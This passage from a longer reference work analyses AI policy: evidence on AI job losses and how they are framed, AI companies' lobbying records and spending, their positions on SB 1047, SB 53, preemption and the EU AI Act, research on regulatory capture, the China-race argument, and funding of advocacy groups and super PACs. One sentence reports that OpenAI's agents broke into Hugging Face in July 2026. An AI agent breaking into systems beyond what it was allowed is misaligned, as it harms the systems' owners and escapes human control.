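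Some job losses do look real, and young people bear most of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers in occupations more exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Young people's employment fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks instead of to assist with them. The researchers also tested whether the cause was the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, when technology companies stopped hiring. The fall remained when they excluded technology firms, and when they compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month, so that a firm's general troubles would affect both groups. This is good evidence, though not conclusive, because employers might cut junior posts in exposed occupations first in any downturn.

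If employers mostly reduce staff by not hiring, layoff announcements are a poor measure of AI's effect. A graduate who never gets an interview doesn't appear in Challenger's count or on a New York form. Employers could be exaggerating AI's part in their layoffs while its effect on hiring goes largely unreported.

### "AI will take jobs" or "managers will cut jobs"

The wording of these predictions leaves out employers' decisions, which can lead to different outcomes from the same software. For example, a hypothetical insurer employs 500 people to handle claims, and new software takes over a fifth of their work. The managers could dismiss 100 people. They could instead stop hiring and, if a tenth of the staff leave each year, lose nearly as many within two years without dismissing anyone. They could also keep everybody and cut the working week from 40 hours to 32 at the same pay, or have the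 same staff settle claims faster.

"AI will take 100 jobs" describes only the first outcome, and makes it sound as if nobody chose it. The natural remedies are then retraining and income support, which help people after they lose their jobs and which taxpayers usually fund. "Managers will cut 100 jobs" prompts readers to ask who agreed to the cuts, and leads them towards bargaining, notice periods and limits on how employers use the software.

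| Speaker | Cause of the losses | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AI company that predicts them | Progress in AI | Retraining, income support, perhaps a tax |
| Employer | Technology, and competitors that use it | Severance pay, retraining |
| Union | Managers and owners | Bargaining rights, limits on deployment |
| Politician critical of the industry | Technology companies and their billionaire owners | Taxes, a shorter working week |
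| Politician who wants faster adoption | Nobody, because the fears are exaggerated | Training and few new rules |

Managers have less freedom than the unions' version implies. If a rival insurer dismisses its 100 people and lowers its prices, the one that shortened the working week may lose customers and eventually have to cut more jobs. This is an argument for industry-wide rules, which unions also want.

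Hollywood's screenwriters won rules on AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. Their contract allows some use of AI, but it forbids studios to make writers use it, requires studios to tell writers when material they are given is machine-written, and prevents studios from using such material to reduce a writer's credit or pay. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, listed stronger bargaining rights first among its principles for AI.

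Unions have an interest in promoting collective bargaining that goes beyond their members' welfare. Only about a tenth of American employees belong to a union, and workers have a good reason to join when they face a threat they can't handle alone. Bargaining is also an imperfect remedy, because it protects people who already have jobs, while the best studies find that the losses fall on young people who haven't been hired yet. A contract that forbids dismissals could even make employers more reluctant to hire graduates. Retraining has a similar weakness, since many of those graduates have only just finished their training.

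Politicians choose among these versions too. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. They blamed the billionaires investing in the technology, and called for a 32-hour week and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. The staff got the figure by asking ChatGPT how much of each occupation's work a machine could do. ChatGPT's maker benefits if people believe it can replace them, and employers won't necessarily cut a job because a machine could do it. Officials in the Trump administration, who want AI adopted quickly and would take the blame for high unemployment, have called the fears overblown.

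In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a bill to collect better evidence. It would require large companies to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off because of AI and how many positions they had decided not to fill for that reason. Announcements and layoff notices miss those unfilled positions. Companies would still be describing their own motives, however, and New York's experience suggests that many would report zero unless someone could check.

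## What do lobbying records show AI companies asking for?

American companies must also report their lobbying on government forms, but most of these records cover money and topics, not what a company asked for. Those requests appear in company letters, replies to government consultations, and papers that journalists have obtained. Lobbyists usually ask for something specific, so their requests should show whether a company wants the policies implied by its public warnings about extinction or lost jobs, which don't commit it to anything.

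### What the forms leave out

Organisations that lobby the US federal government report every three months under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) gives the company's lobbying spending for the last quarter of 2025 as $890,000. It names four lobbyists, who contacted both houses of Congress, the White House Office and the departments of Commerce and Labor. It describes what they discussed only as artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy.

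OpenAI doesn't have to disclose how much it spent on each of these topics, which side it took or what its lobbyists argued. "Copyright" could mean that it wants more freedom to train models on other people's books, or more protection for its own software. Anyone who follows the industry would guess the first, but only because OpenAI has argued for it elsewhere.

Under the law, organisations should name the bills they lobby on where practicable, and some do. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills from older filings, including one against deceptive AI in elections and the CREATE AI Act, which would give academic researchers access to computing power. It also lists lobbyists' earlier government jobs. OpenAI lobbyist Tony Samp had been a senior policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, who sponsored the CREATE AI Act. This connection is a plausible channel of influence,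 but it doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted the bill to pass.

Companies on opposite sides of a bill can file almost identical reports, because they can name the bill without stating their position. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists the GAIN AI Act among Anthropic's lobbying topics for the third quarter of 2025. The bill would have made chip makers serve American customers before they sold advanced chips to China. Anthropic favoured tighter limits on those sales, while Nvidia publicly attacked the bill, saying it addressed a problem that didn't exist.

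Some lobbying doesn't appear in the records. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying needn't register, so a chief executive can call a minister without appearing on any list. The federal form also isn't designed to record lobbying in state capitals, where legislators passed the two American safety laws on the most advanced models.

The European Union's Transparency Register has similar gaps. Companies that want to meet senior EU officials generally have to register. They estimate their yearly lobbying costs within a range, give the number of people involved and name the laws they are trying to influence, such as the AI Act, but they don't have to state what they want changed. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that studied the AI standards committee, used the register in 2025 to estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year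 on lobbying in Brussels. The European Commission separately publishes lists of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists.

### How much the companies spend

The table gives recent federal lobbying totals for seven American companies. The figures for April to June 2026 come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The half-year totals come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. For the annual figures, Amazon's come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) and Nvidia's from Pritchard (2026), *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*.

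| Company | April to June 2026 | Another recent total |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | $5.9 million, July to September 2026 |
| Google | $3.57 million | about $6.5 million, January to June 2026 |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | about $5 million, January to June 2026 |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $3.53 million, January to June 2026 |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $4.97 million in 2025 |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $2.22 million, January to June 2026 |
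| Amazon | less than Meta | $17.89 million in 2025 |

The newer companies are catching up in lobbying spending. Anthropic spent nearly three times as much in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, and OpenAI nearly twice as much, while Google and Microsoft spent about the same. POGO, a group that monitors government, found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter.

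These totals vary by source. POGO's percentage implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million from April to June, but their figures in the table add up to $4.4 million. Issue One puts Google's parent company, Alphabet, at $5.3 million for a quarter in which Axios has Google at $3.57 million. Subsidiaries that file separately could explain part of the difference. Researchers may also count some money twice, because a company's own total should already include its payments to outside lobbying firms, which report the same money as income. Companies may also choose among three accounting methods, two of which follow tax law instead of the lobbying act. Small differences between companies' totals are therefore weak evidence that one spent more than another.

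Trade associations make the money even harder to follow. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) describes a campaign of nearly $10.5 million to keep the industry's right to sell technology to China. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct it through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he had long been a board member. Pritchard checked the total against the public filings and couldn't trace $3.7 million of it. CBS may have counted differently, or the money may have paid for work the forms don't cover. Either way, someone who searched the filings for Nvidia alone would have missed much of the effort.

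Counts of AI lobbyists include people who don't work for AI companies. *Generative Influence*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Copyright holders and others have their own reasons to lobby on AI, and some of them want the opposite of what OpenAI wants.

These sums are small compared with the companies' revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $11.6 billion, so it spent roughly 17 cents on federal lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue. AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave far more to super PACs and similar groups before the midterm elections, over $180 million according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A small lobbying budget can still be effective because a meeting costs little and a single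 clause in a law can be worth billions.

### What OpenAI told Brussels and Washington

The best-known record of what an AI company asked for concerns the EU's AI Act. In June 2023, Billy Perrigo of *TIME* reported on papers he had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They included a seven-page document that OpenAI had sent officials in September 2022, while legislators were still drafting the law.

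Some legislators wanted to add general-purpose models to the "high-risk" group because customers can build almost anything on them. That group includes hiring software and carries the Act's heaviest duties. OpenAI objected that GPT-3, the language model it was then selling, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, though it accepted that customers might use the model in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that could have classed systems as high-risk for producing text or pictures that people might mistake for human work.

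Eight months later, Sam Altman asked a US Senate committee for much stricter regulation. He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. The contrast led critics to accuse OpenAI of asking for regulation in public and resisting it in private.

The two requests are less contradictory than they look. In Brussels, OpenAI objected to duties on a product it was already selling, and in Washington Altman mainly proposed licences for more powerful models that might come later. Someone could sincerely believe that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that its successors might be catastrophic. But this position also suits OpenAI, because the strict rules always apply to the next model. OpenAI also framed the danger differently for each audience. In its paper, it attributed the danger to how customers use a model,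 as the misuse framing does, while Altman testified that it comes from what the model can do.

The later record is harder to reconcile.

| Date | Audience | What OpenAI or Altman asked for |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | EU officials | No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose models |
| May 2023 | US Senate | Licences for the most capable models |
| August 2024 | California legislators | Safety rules from Congress, not from the state |
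| March 2025 | White House | Relief from state AI laws |
| May 2025 | US Senate | No government approval before release, which Altman called "disastrous" for America's lead |
| September 2026 | The public | Regulation, with independent tests before release |

One explanation is that OpenAI asks for whatever the government of the day might grant. In 2023 the Biden administration was preparing an executive order on AI, and by 2025 the Trump administration opposed new rules. The last row doesn't fit that explanation, since Trump still resisted regulation in September 2026. OpenAI may have changed its mind after its agents broke into Hugging Face that July, or it may have wanted to influence rules it now thought inevitable. Neither public statements nor the European papers can show which. OpenAI wrote the papers to persuade officials, though not for publication, so they are better evidence of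 what the company wanted than of why.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's paper had any effect. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't treat all general-purpose models as high-risk, and Sarah Chander, a digital rights campaigner, told *TIME* that OpenAI "got what they asked for". But Google and Microsoft had made similar requests. Legislators also added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI told *TIME* that it supported making these models a separate category.

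### Where the companies disagreed

Companies' letters and public statements on particular bills reveal more than the disclosure forms do. The table covers five measures: California's failed SB 1047, the two state safety laws that followed it, federal preemption, and the EU's Digital Omnibus. The omnibus, in force since July 2026, postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

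| Measure | For | Against | Asked for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Elon Musk, who ran xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Meta | Google, Microsoft |
| SB 53, California (signed in 2025) | Anthropic | Trade groups with Google and Amazon among their members | OpenAI; Meta, which called it a step in the right direction |
| RAISE Act, New York (signed in 2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic, once the governor had agreed amendments | The AI Alliance, a trade group that includes Meta, in its original form | Anthropic, which thought the original too broad |
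| Federal preemption of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Anthropic, when Congress considered a ten-year ban in 2025 | Anthropic, which wants a federal minimum that states can exceed in most areas |
| Digital Omnibus, EU (in force since 2026) | Google, Meta and Amazon, through the trade group CCIA Europe | Mainly consumer and civil rights groups | CCIA Europe, which wanted it to go further |

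The clearest disagreement is between Anthropic and almost every other AI company, so it is misleading to speak of what "the industry" wants. But Anthropic has also asked legislators for less regulation. In July 2024 it offered to support SB 1047 if they dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Legislators accepted many of its suggestions, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the benefits of the revised bill probably outweighed its costs. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety plans. Anthropic already published plans of this kind, so it gave up little by supporting the law.

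In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI gave few reasons that concerned the bill itself. It argued that Congress should regulate the most advanced models and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision, and that leaving the state would be pointless because the bill covered any company that did business there. The bill also placed lighter duties on developers than the licences Altman had requested fifteen months earlier. OpenAI could answer that a state law is different from a national licence, but the federal regulation it preferred didn't exist when it opposed the bill.

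The same difficulty applies to preemption. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) describes preemption as a dominant lobbying subject of 2025, when Congress considered adding it to a tax and spending law. *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among those pushing for "blanket" preemption. The companies prefer to talk about a "patchwork" of state laws that would be expensive to follow.

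That is a reasonable complaint, because a developer can't easily build one version of a model for Ohio and another for Illinois. But it supports replacing state laws with a national one, and the ten-year ban proposed in 2025 contained no national safety rules. Amodei had called the ban "far too blunt an instrument", and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The patchwork is also smaller than the number of state AI laws suggests, because most of them place no specific duties on private companies.

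In Europe, the companies asked for "simplification" instead of preemption. The Commission's main reason for delaying the high-risk rules was that the standards organisations hadn't finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. That reason didn't depend on lobbying, but companies also had an interest in the delay. Working out how much their lobbying contributed would require drafts and meeting records.

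### Which arguments dominate the news?

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to measure how companies and governments justify weaker oversight of AI. The team, led from Trinity College Dublin, first listed 27 ways companies can influence or evade regulation, in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The list includes lobbying, political donations, ignoring existing laws, exaggerating what a technology can do, and ethics washing.

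The researchers then read 100 news articles. They picked 25 at random from articles that team members had shared with one another. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around four events between October 2023 and March 2025: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the AI Act. Two people read each article, recorded every method of influence they found, and noted in their own words any argument that someone in the article used to justify it.

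The researchers recorded 249 instances. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17 percent of cases and interpreted them in a questionable way in 14 percent, making these two ways of evading the law among the most common methods. The researchers also found arguments justifying capture in 49 articles and grouped them into 11 recurring narratives.

| | All 100 articles | The 25 shared articles | The 75 Reuters reports |
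|---|---|---|---|
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 16 percent | 24 percent | 13 percent |
| "Red tape" | 15 percent | 28 percent | 11 percent |
| Lobbying reported | about 12 percent | 40 percent | 3 percent |

The third most common narrative was national interest. None of the top three is about extinction. People who used them argued that rules are too expensive, out of date or dangerous for the country, which is much closer to the dismissive framing. In this sample, at least, complaints about bureaucracy were more prominent than fear of extinction, which counts against the theory that such fear is the industry's main lobbying tool.

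The Reuters column is the better guide, because the team had deliberately collected the other articles as examples of capture. The gap in reported lobbying, 40 percent against 3, shows how much the choice of articles matters. Even the Reuters figures come from one news agency and involve small numbers, with 13 percent representing just ten of the 75 articles.

The search may also have missed stories about extinction. To narrow down 24,629 results, the researchers kept only headlines with at least one word from a list that included company names, "antitrust", "rule" and "summit", but not "safety" or "risk". Reports on the British summit, where extinction was a central topic, could still be included. A story about an executive's warning might be left out if its headline didn't name the company or use another word on the list.

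Judging what counts as capture was difficult too. Before discussing their answers, the two readers of each article had recorded exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 articles. They agreed on at least one method for another 44, and on none for the remaining 35. They then settled each disagreement by rereading the text, and dropped a case if either reader still found the evidence too weak. This is a reasonable way to reach agreement, but another team might well have reached different conclusions.

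Birhane and colleagues state that they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs. A news report of a company complaining about red tape is evidence that the company complained, but legislators may have ignored the complaint. The researchers nevertheless conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which goes beyond what a count of news reports can support.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call a policy "capture" only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. By that stricter definition, most of the 249 instances are possible routes to capture. Wei and colleagues also point out that some industry influence is desirable because regulators need technical knowledge that companies have.

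Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy from universities, government and civic groups in the United States. The experts described how they thought companies exert influence:

- Setting the agenda, in 15 interviews
- Direct advocacy to legislators, in 13
- Influence over academic research, in 10
- Control of information that governments lack, in 9

Agenda-setting is close to what this reference calls framing. The experts thought companies spread arguments against regulation and steered discussion towards some problems and away from others. They mainly feared that there would be no rules, weak rules, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. The third fear is compatible with the distraction hypothesis, but the first two match the complaints about innovation and red tape that Birhane's team found in the news two years later.

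None of the 17 interviewees spoke for a company, so these interviews show what informed outsiders believe. Outsiders mostly see companies' public influence, so they may overrate agenda-setting and underrate private meetings. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of companies' complaints about regulatory capture when they seem self-serving, and cite statements by Andreessen Horowitz and others who oppose safety rules.

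### The race with China

The national-interest argument is usually that America is in a race with China, and that if America slows down, China will build the most powerful AI first and everyone will be worse off. Companies have used this argument to support a wide range of requests.

| Request | Who has made it | How the race supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow sales of advanced chips to China | Nvidia | Otherwise Chinese developers will buy from Huawei, and the world may come to depend on Chinese technology |
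| Restrict those sales | Anthropic | Chips are what Chinese developers lack most |
| Let companies train models on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Chinese developers will use the material anyway |
| Block state AI laws | OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia | Fifty sets of rules would slow American companies |
| Avoid approval before release | Altman in 2025, David Sacks | Models would wait while China went ahead |
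| Protect freely downloadable models | Meta | Other countries would otherwise build on Chinese ones |

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI used the argument to support several of these requests. It wrote that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies didn't, "the race for AI is effectively over". That might be true, but whether authors should be paid is a separate question. A government concerned about both issues could let companies use the books and make them pay a fee.

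Nvidia and Anthropic both argue from the premise that the US is in a race with China, but they support opposite policies on chips. Accepting the premise doesn't settle which policy is better, because that depends on whether Huawei could soon make enough good chips for the whole Chinese market. If it could, American restrictions would mostly cost Nvidia sales, but otherwise each chip Nvidia sells helps a Chinese developer train a better model. The answer could change from year to year as Huawei's factories improve.

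Each company's view matches its commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips, while Anthropic buys large amounts of computing power and competes with the Chinese models that exported chips would help train. Amazon and Microsoft also buy chips in huge quantities, and both supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers like them priority.

The race argument against safety rules depends on how much of America's lead a rule would erase, but people who make the argument seldom give an estimate. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and each new model must wait 60 days for approval. If developers keep working on the next model during the wait, every release comes 60 days later than it would have, and the lead falls to about four months and stays there. If the wait also delays work on the next model, the loss grows with each generation, and the lead is gone after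 three. Amodei's proposal to stop a new model from helping to build its successor during a waiting period could cause this growing delay, which may be one reason he combines it with tighter limits on chips for China.

A company can also use the race with China to shift responsibility, describing its decision to release a model before it has finished testing it as a response to Beijing, much as an employer can describe layoffs as a response to technology. Competition from China is real, but American companies are also racing one another and would have reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry. Kayser-Bril's observation about the 2023 letter applies here too, since the executives who signed it kept developing AI when their nearest rivals were mostly American.

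If a company is willing to lose money over an argument, that is some evidence that it believes the argument. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies under majority Chinese ownership, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei also kept attacking chip sales to China in January 2026, two months after Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Neither decision proves that restrictions work, and a reputation for patriotism may help a company that sells to the American government. But both decisions are better evidence of Anthropic's motives than its lobbying filings are.

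## Who pays for each framing?

Companies pay lobbyists to argue their case. Much of the rest of the argument about AI comes from nonprofit groups, academics, journalists and election candidates, and a fairly small number of donors supply a large part of their funding.

### Donors worried about catastrophe

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the best-known funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stephen McAleese, who writes about AI safety, counted about $336 million for AI safety in its public grants database up to 2023, roughly an eighth of everything it had given. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, received more than $9 million of this in 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts, whose surveys Scott Alexander cites as evidence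 that researchers are worried, has also received grants.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave away about $34 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI. He also helped found the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. Its largest gift, in 2021, was digital coins then worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who had received them unsolicited from the promoters of a joke currency.

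Some of these donors have money in the companies they worry about. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million first investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then still purely a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI. Daniela Amodei is now Anthropic's president, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) describes Coefficient Giving as having close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic.

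Both investors have responded to objections about their stakes in Anthropic. Moskovitz reportedly moved his shares, worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025 so that he wouldn't profit from them. Tallinn has said that he invests partly to take the place of investors who care less about safety, and admits that Anthropic is spreading a technology he fears.

These donors' shares in Anthropic can't explain why they first took up AI risk, because Open Philanthropy made it a priority around 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. The shares could still affect which remedies the donors support. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop or to keep the most responsible ones in the lead. Keeping Anthropic in the lead would also enrich its early investors.

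This conflict will probably grow. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and since the company listed its shares in November 2026 they have had far more to give. Groups that work on catastrophic risk could come to depend on donations from one AI company's staff.

### Foundations that fund work on bias, jobs and democracy

The Ford and MacArthur foundations and Omidyar Network, which is funded by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, are among the main funders of work on present harms. Ford and MacArthur were among the donors who gave Timnit Gebru $3.7 million to start the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021. In November 2023 ten foundations promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025 another group of ten, again including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, launched the Humanity AI coalition and promised $500 million over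 five years. The coalition focuses on democracy, education, culture, work and security.

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about twice what Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) spent on AI safety in 2023. The comparison is rough because pledged money may not all be paid, Humanity AI covers much more than bias and jobs, and Coefficient Giving has expanded its AI work since 2023. Still, the critics of extinction talk are better funded than they sometimes suggest.

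These foundations have ties to the technology industry as well. The Mozilla Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, owns a company that earns most of its revenue by making Google the default search engine in its browser. Endowments such as Ford's and MacArthur's invest widely, so they almost certainly own some AI shares. If a Ford grantee persuaded Congress to break up Google, the endowment might lose money. The foundations' financial interest, if it matters at all, therefore conflicts with what their grantees campaign for.

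### Companies' research grants

AI companies pay for research that fits several framings of AI risk. In 2019 Amazon put $10 million into an AI fairness programme run with the US National Science Foundation, which alone chose the projects. That year Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for an institute on AI ethics. In December 2023 OpenAI, with help from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

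| Years | Payer | Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2023 | Open Philanthropy | AI safety | about $336 million |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute | about $665 million in cryptocurrency |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly AI safety | about $34 million |
| 2023 | Ten foundations | AI in the public interest | over $200 million, promised |
| 2025 to 2030 | Humanity AI | Democracy, education, culture, work, security | $500 million, promised |
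| 2019 | Amazon | Fairness | $10 million |
| 2019 | Facebook | Ethics | $7.5 million |
| 2023 | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | Control of more capable AI | $10 million |

The companies' sums look small, but they reach many people. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) checked the funding of computer science professors working on AI at four leading North American universities. Of those whose funding they could establish, more than half had taken money from large technology companies. In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit parent promised $25 billion for health research and protection against AI risks, so it may soon outspend everyone in the table.

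A grant can influence researchers even if the donor never gives them instructions. By 2017, the think tank New America had received more than $21 million from Google, Schmidt and his family foundation. That year Barry Lynn, who worked there, praised a European fine against Google. New America soon parted with his whole team, including Matt Stoller, the critic of Amodei's proposals. It said the cause was Lynn's conduct towards colleagues and that Google had nothing to do with it. Whatever the reason, researchers elsewhere could conclude that criticising a donor was risky.

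### Who pays for the dismissive framing?

David Sacks calls the groups that worry about AI catastrophe the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He says a few billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, pay for the papers, campaigns and policy staff that make a fringe fear look respectable. The donors are few, as he says, but their money can't easily explain the worry AI Impacts found among researchers who had barely considered the subject.

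In November 2025, the *New York Times* counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held while advising Trump on AI, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks called the article a hoax and said he had sold much of what he owned at a loss. The White House had given him an ethics waiver, saying his remaining interests were too small to affect his judgement.

The largest known funders of the dismissive framing are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who have spent the money on elections. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's database of political money, lists two $12.5 million payments from each man to the super PAC of that name, in August 2025 and February 2026. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, owns shares in many AI start-ups, and new rules could cost those companies money. Andreessen published his manifesto two years before his first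 payment, so he didn't invent the opinion for the campaign. But he was already investing in AI when he wrote it, so the date is weaker evidence about his motives than Amodei's 2013 discussion is about Amodei's.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave the super PAC Leading the Future another $25 million in September 2025. Curi reports that Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of the same size, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. OpenAI's chief executive was asking for regulation that autumn, while the super PAC Brockman had helped start was still campaigning for lighter rules.

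### The committees of 2026

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. It has separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans. It wants one national law that would override stricter state rules. Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and has the same structure. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of Public First. Meta has its own committees, which concentrate on state elections.

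| Network | Largest known donors | Money raised | Spent for or against candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | $80.8 million in filings; over $140 million by its own count | $37.6 million |
| Public First | Anthropic, $20 million; Dario Amodei, $1 million | $80 million by its own count, to June | $26.4 million |
| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million or $110 million | $1.9 million by June 22 |

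Leading the Future's own total comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It covers affiliated groups, including Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, and may have included gifts that donors promised but never made. Public First Action's total comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The $26.4 million is the sum of figures from two pages of an election tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI policy. *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) gives $18.49 million for the network's Democratic arm, and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) gives $7.88 million for its Republican arm.

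The figures for Meta conflict. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists $45 million for one committee and $65 million for two new ones. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) assigns the $65 million to the older committee and a Californian one. Meta had given the Californian committee $20 million, which added to the $45 million makes $65 million, so Axios probably counted some of the money twice. The low spending figure, from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), may leave out some state races.

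AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future spent less than half of that, so the industry's spending didn't simply overwhelm its opponents'. Curi reports that safety groups and individual donors who favour regulation, including a tech workers' group called Guardrails Alliance, had spent $48 million by October. Cryptocurrency companies' super PACs spent about $170 million, more than twice as much as all the AI super PACs together.

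### Money without names

Both networks hide some of their donors. NOTUS explains that a nonprofit can run an advertisement praising or attacking a candidate's record on AI, and if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it need only report its total income to the tax authorities once a year. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A campaign finance watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

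Public First campaigns for transparency from AI companies, which makes its own secrecy more awkward. By September 30 its three super PACs had raised about $30 million, excluding transfers among them, and about $24 million came from Public First Action. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists the known donors to the lead committee. Most of the large donors work at Anthropic, but some work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

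Anthropic stipulated that its $20 million mustn't go towards influencing federal elections. If Public First Action kept to that, the $24 million came from other donors, most of whom the public can't identify. The restriction may also matter less than it appears to, because a group that can pay for its staff and issue campaigns with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises the secrecy, and the criticism is somewhat more credible because Transformer is sympathetic to the cause. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has taken money from Coefficient Giving.

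Citation Needed's *Public First* describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder, which nobody outside the network can confirm. If Public First Action really had raised $80 million by June, Anthropic's gift was a quarter of the total. The page also reports that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its business. Andreessen and Horowitz face the same suspicion, and the filings support it equally well in both cases, since they show that the donors could gain but not why they gave.

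### The contest over Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the state's RAISE Act. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of its total spending on candidates.

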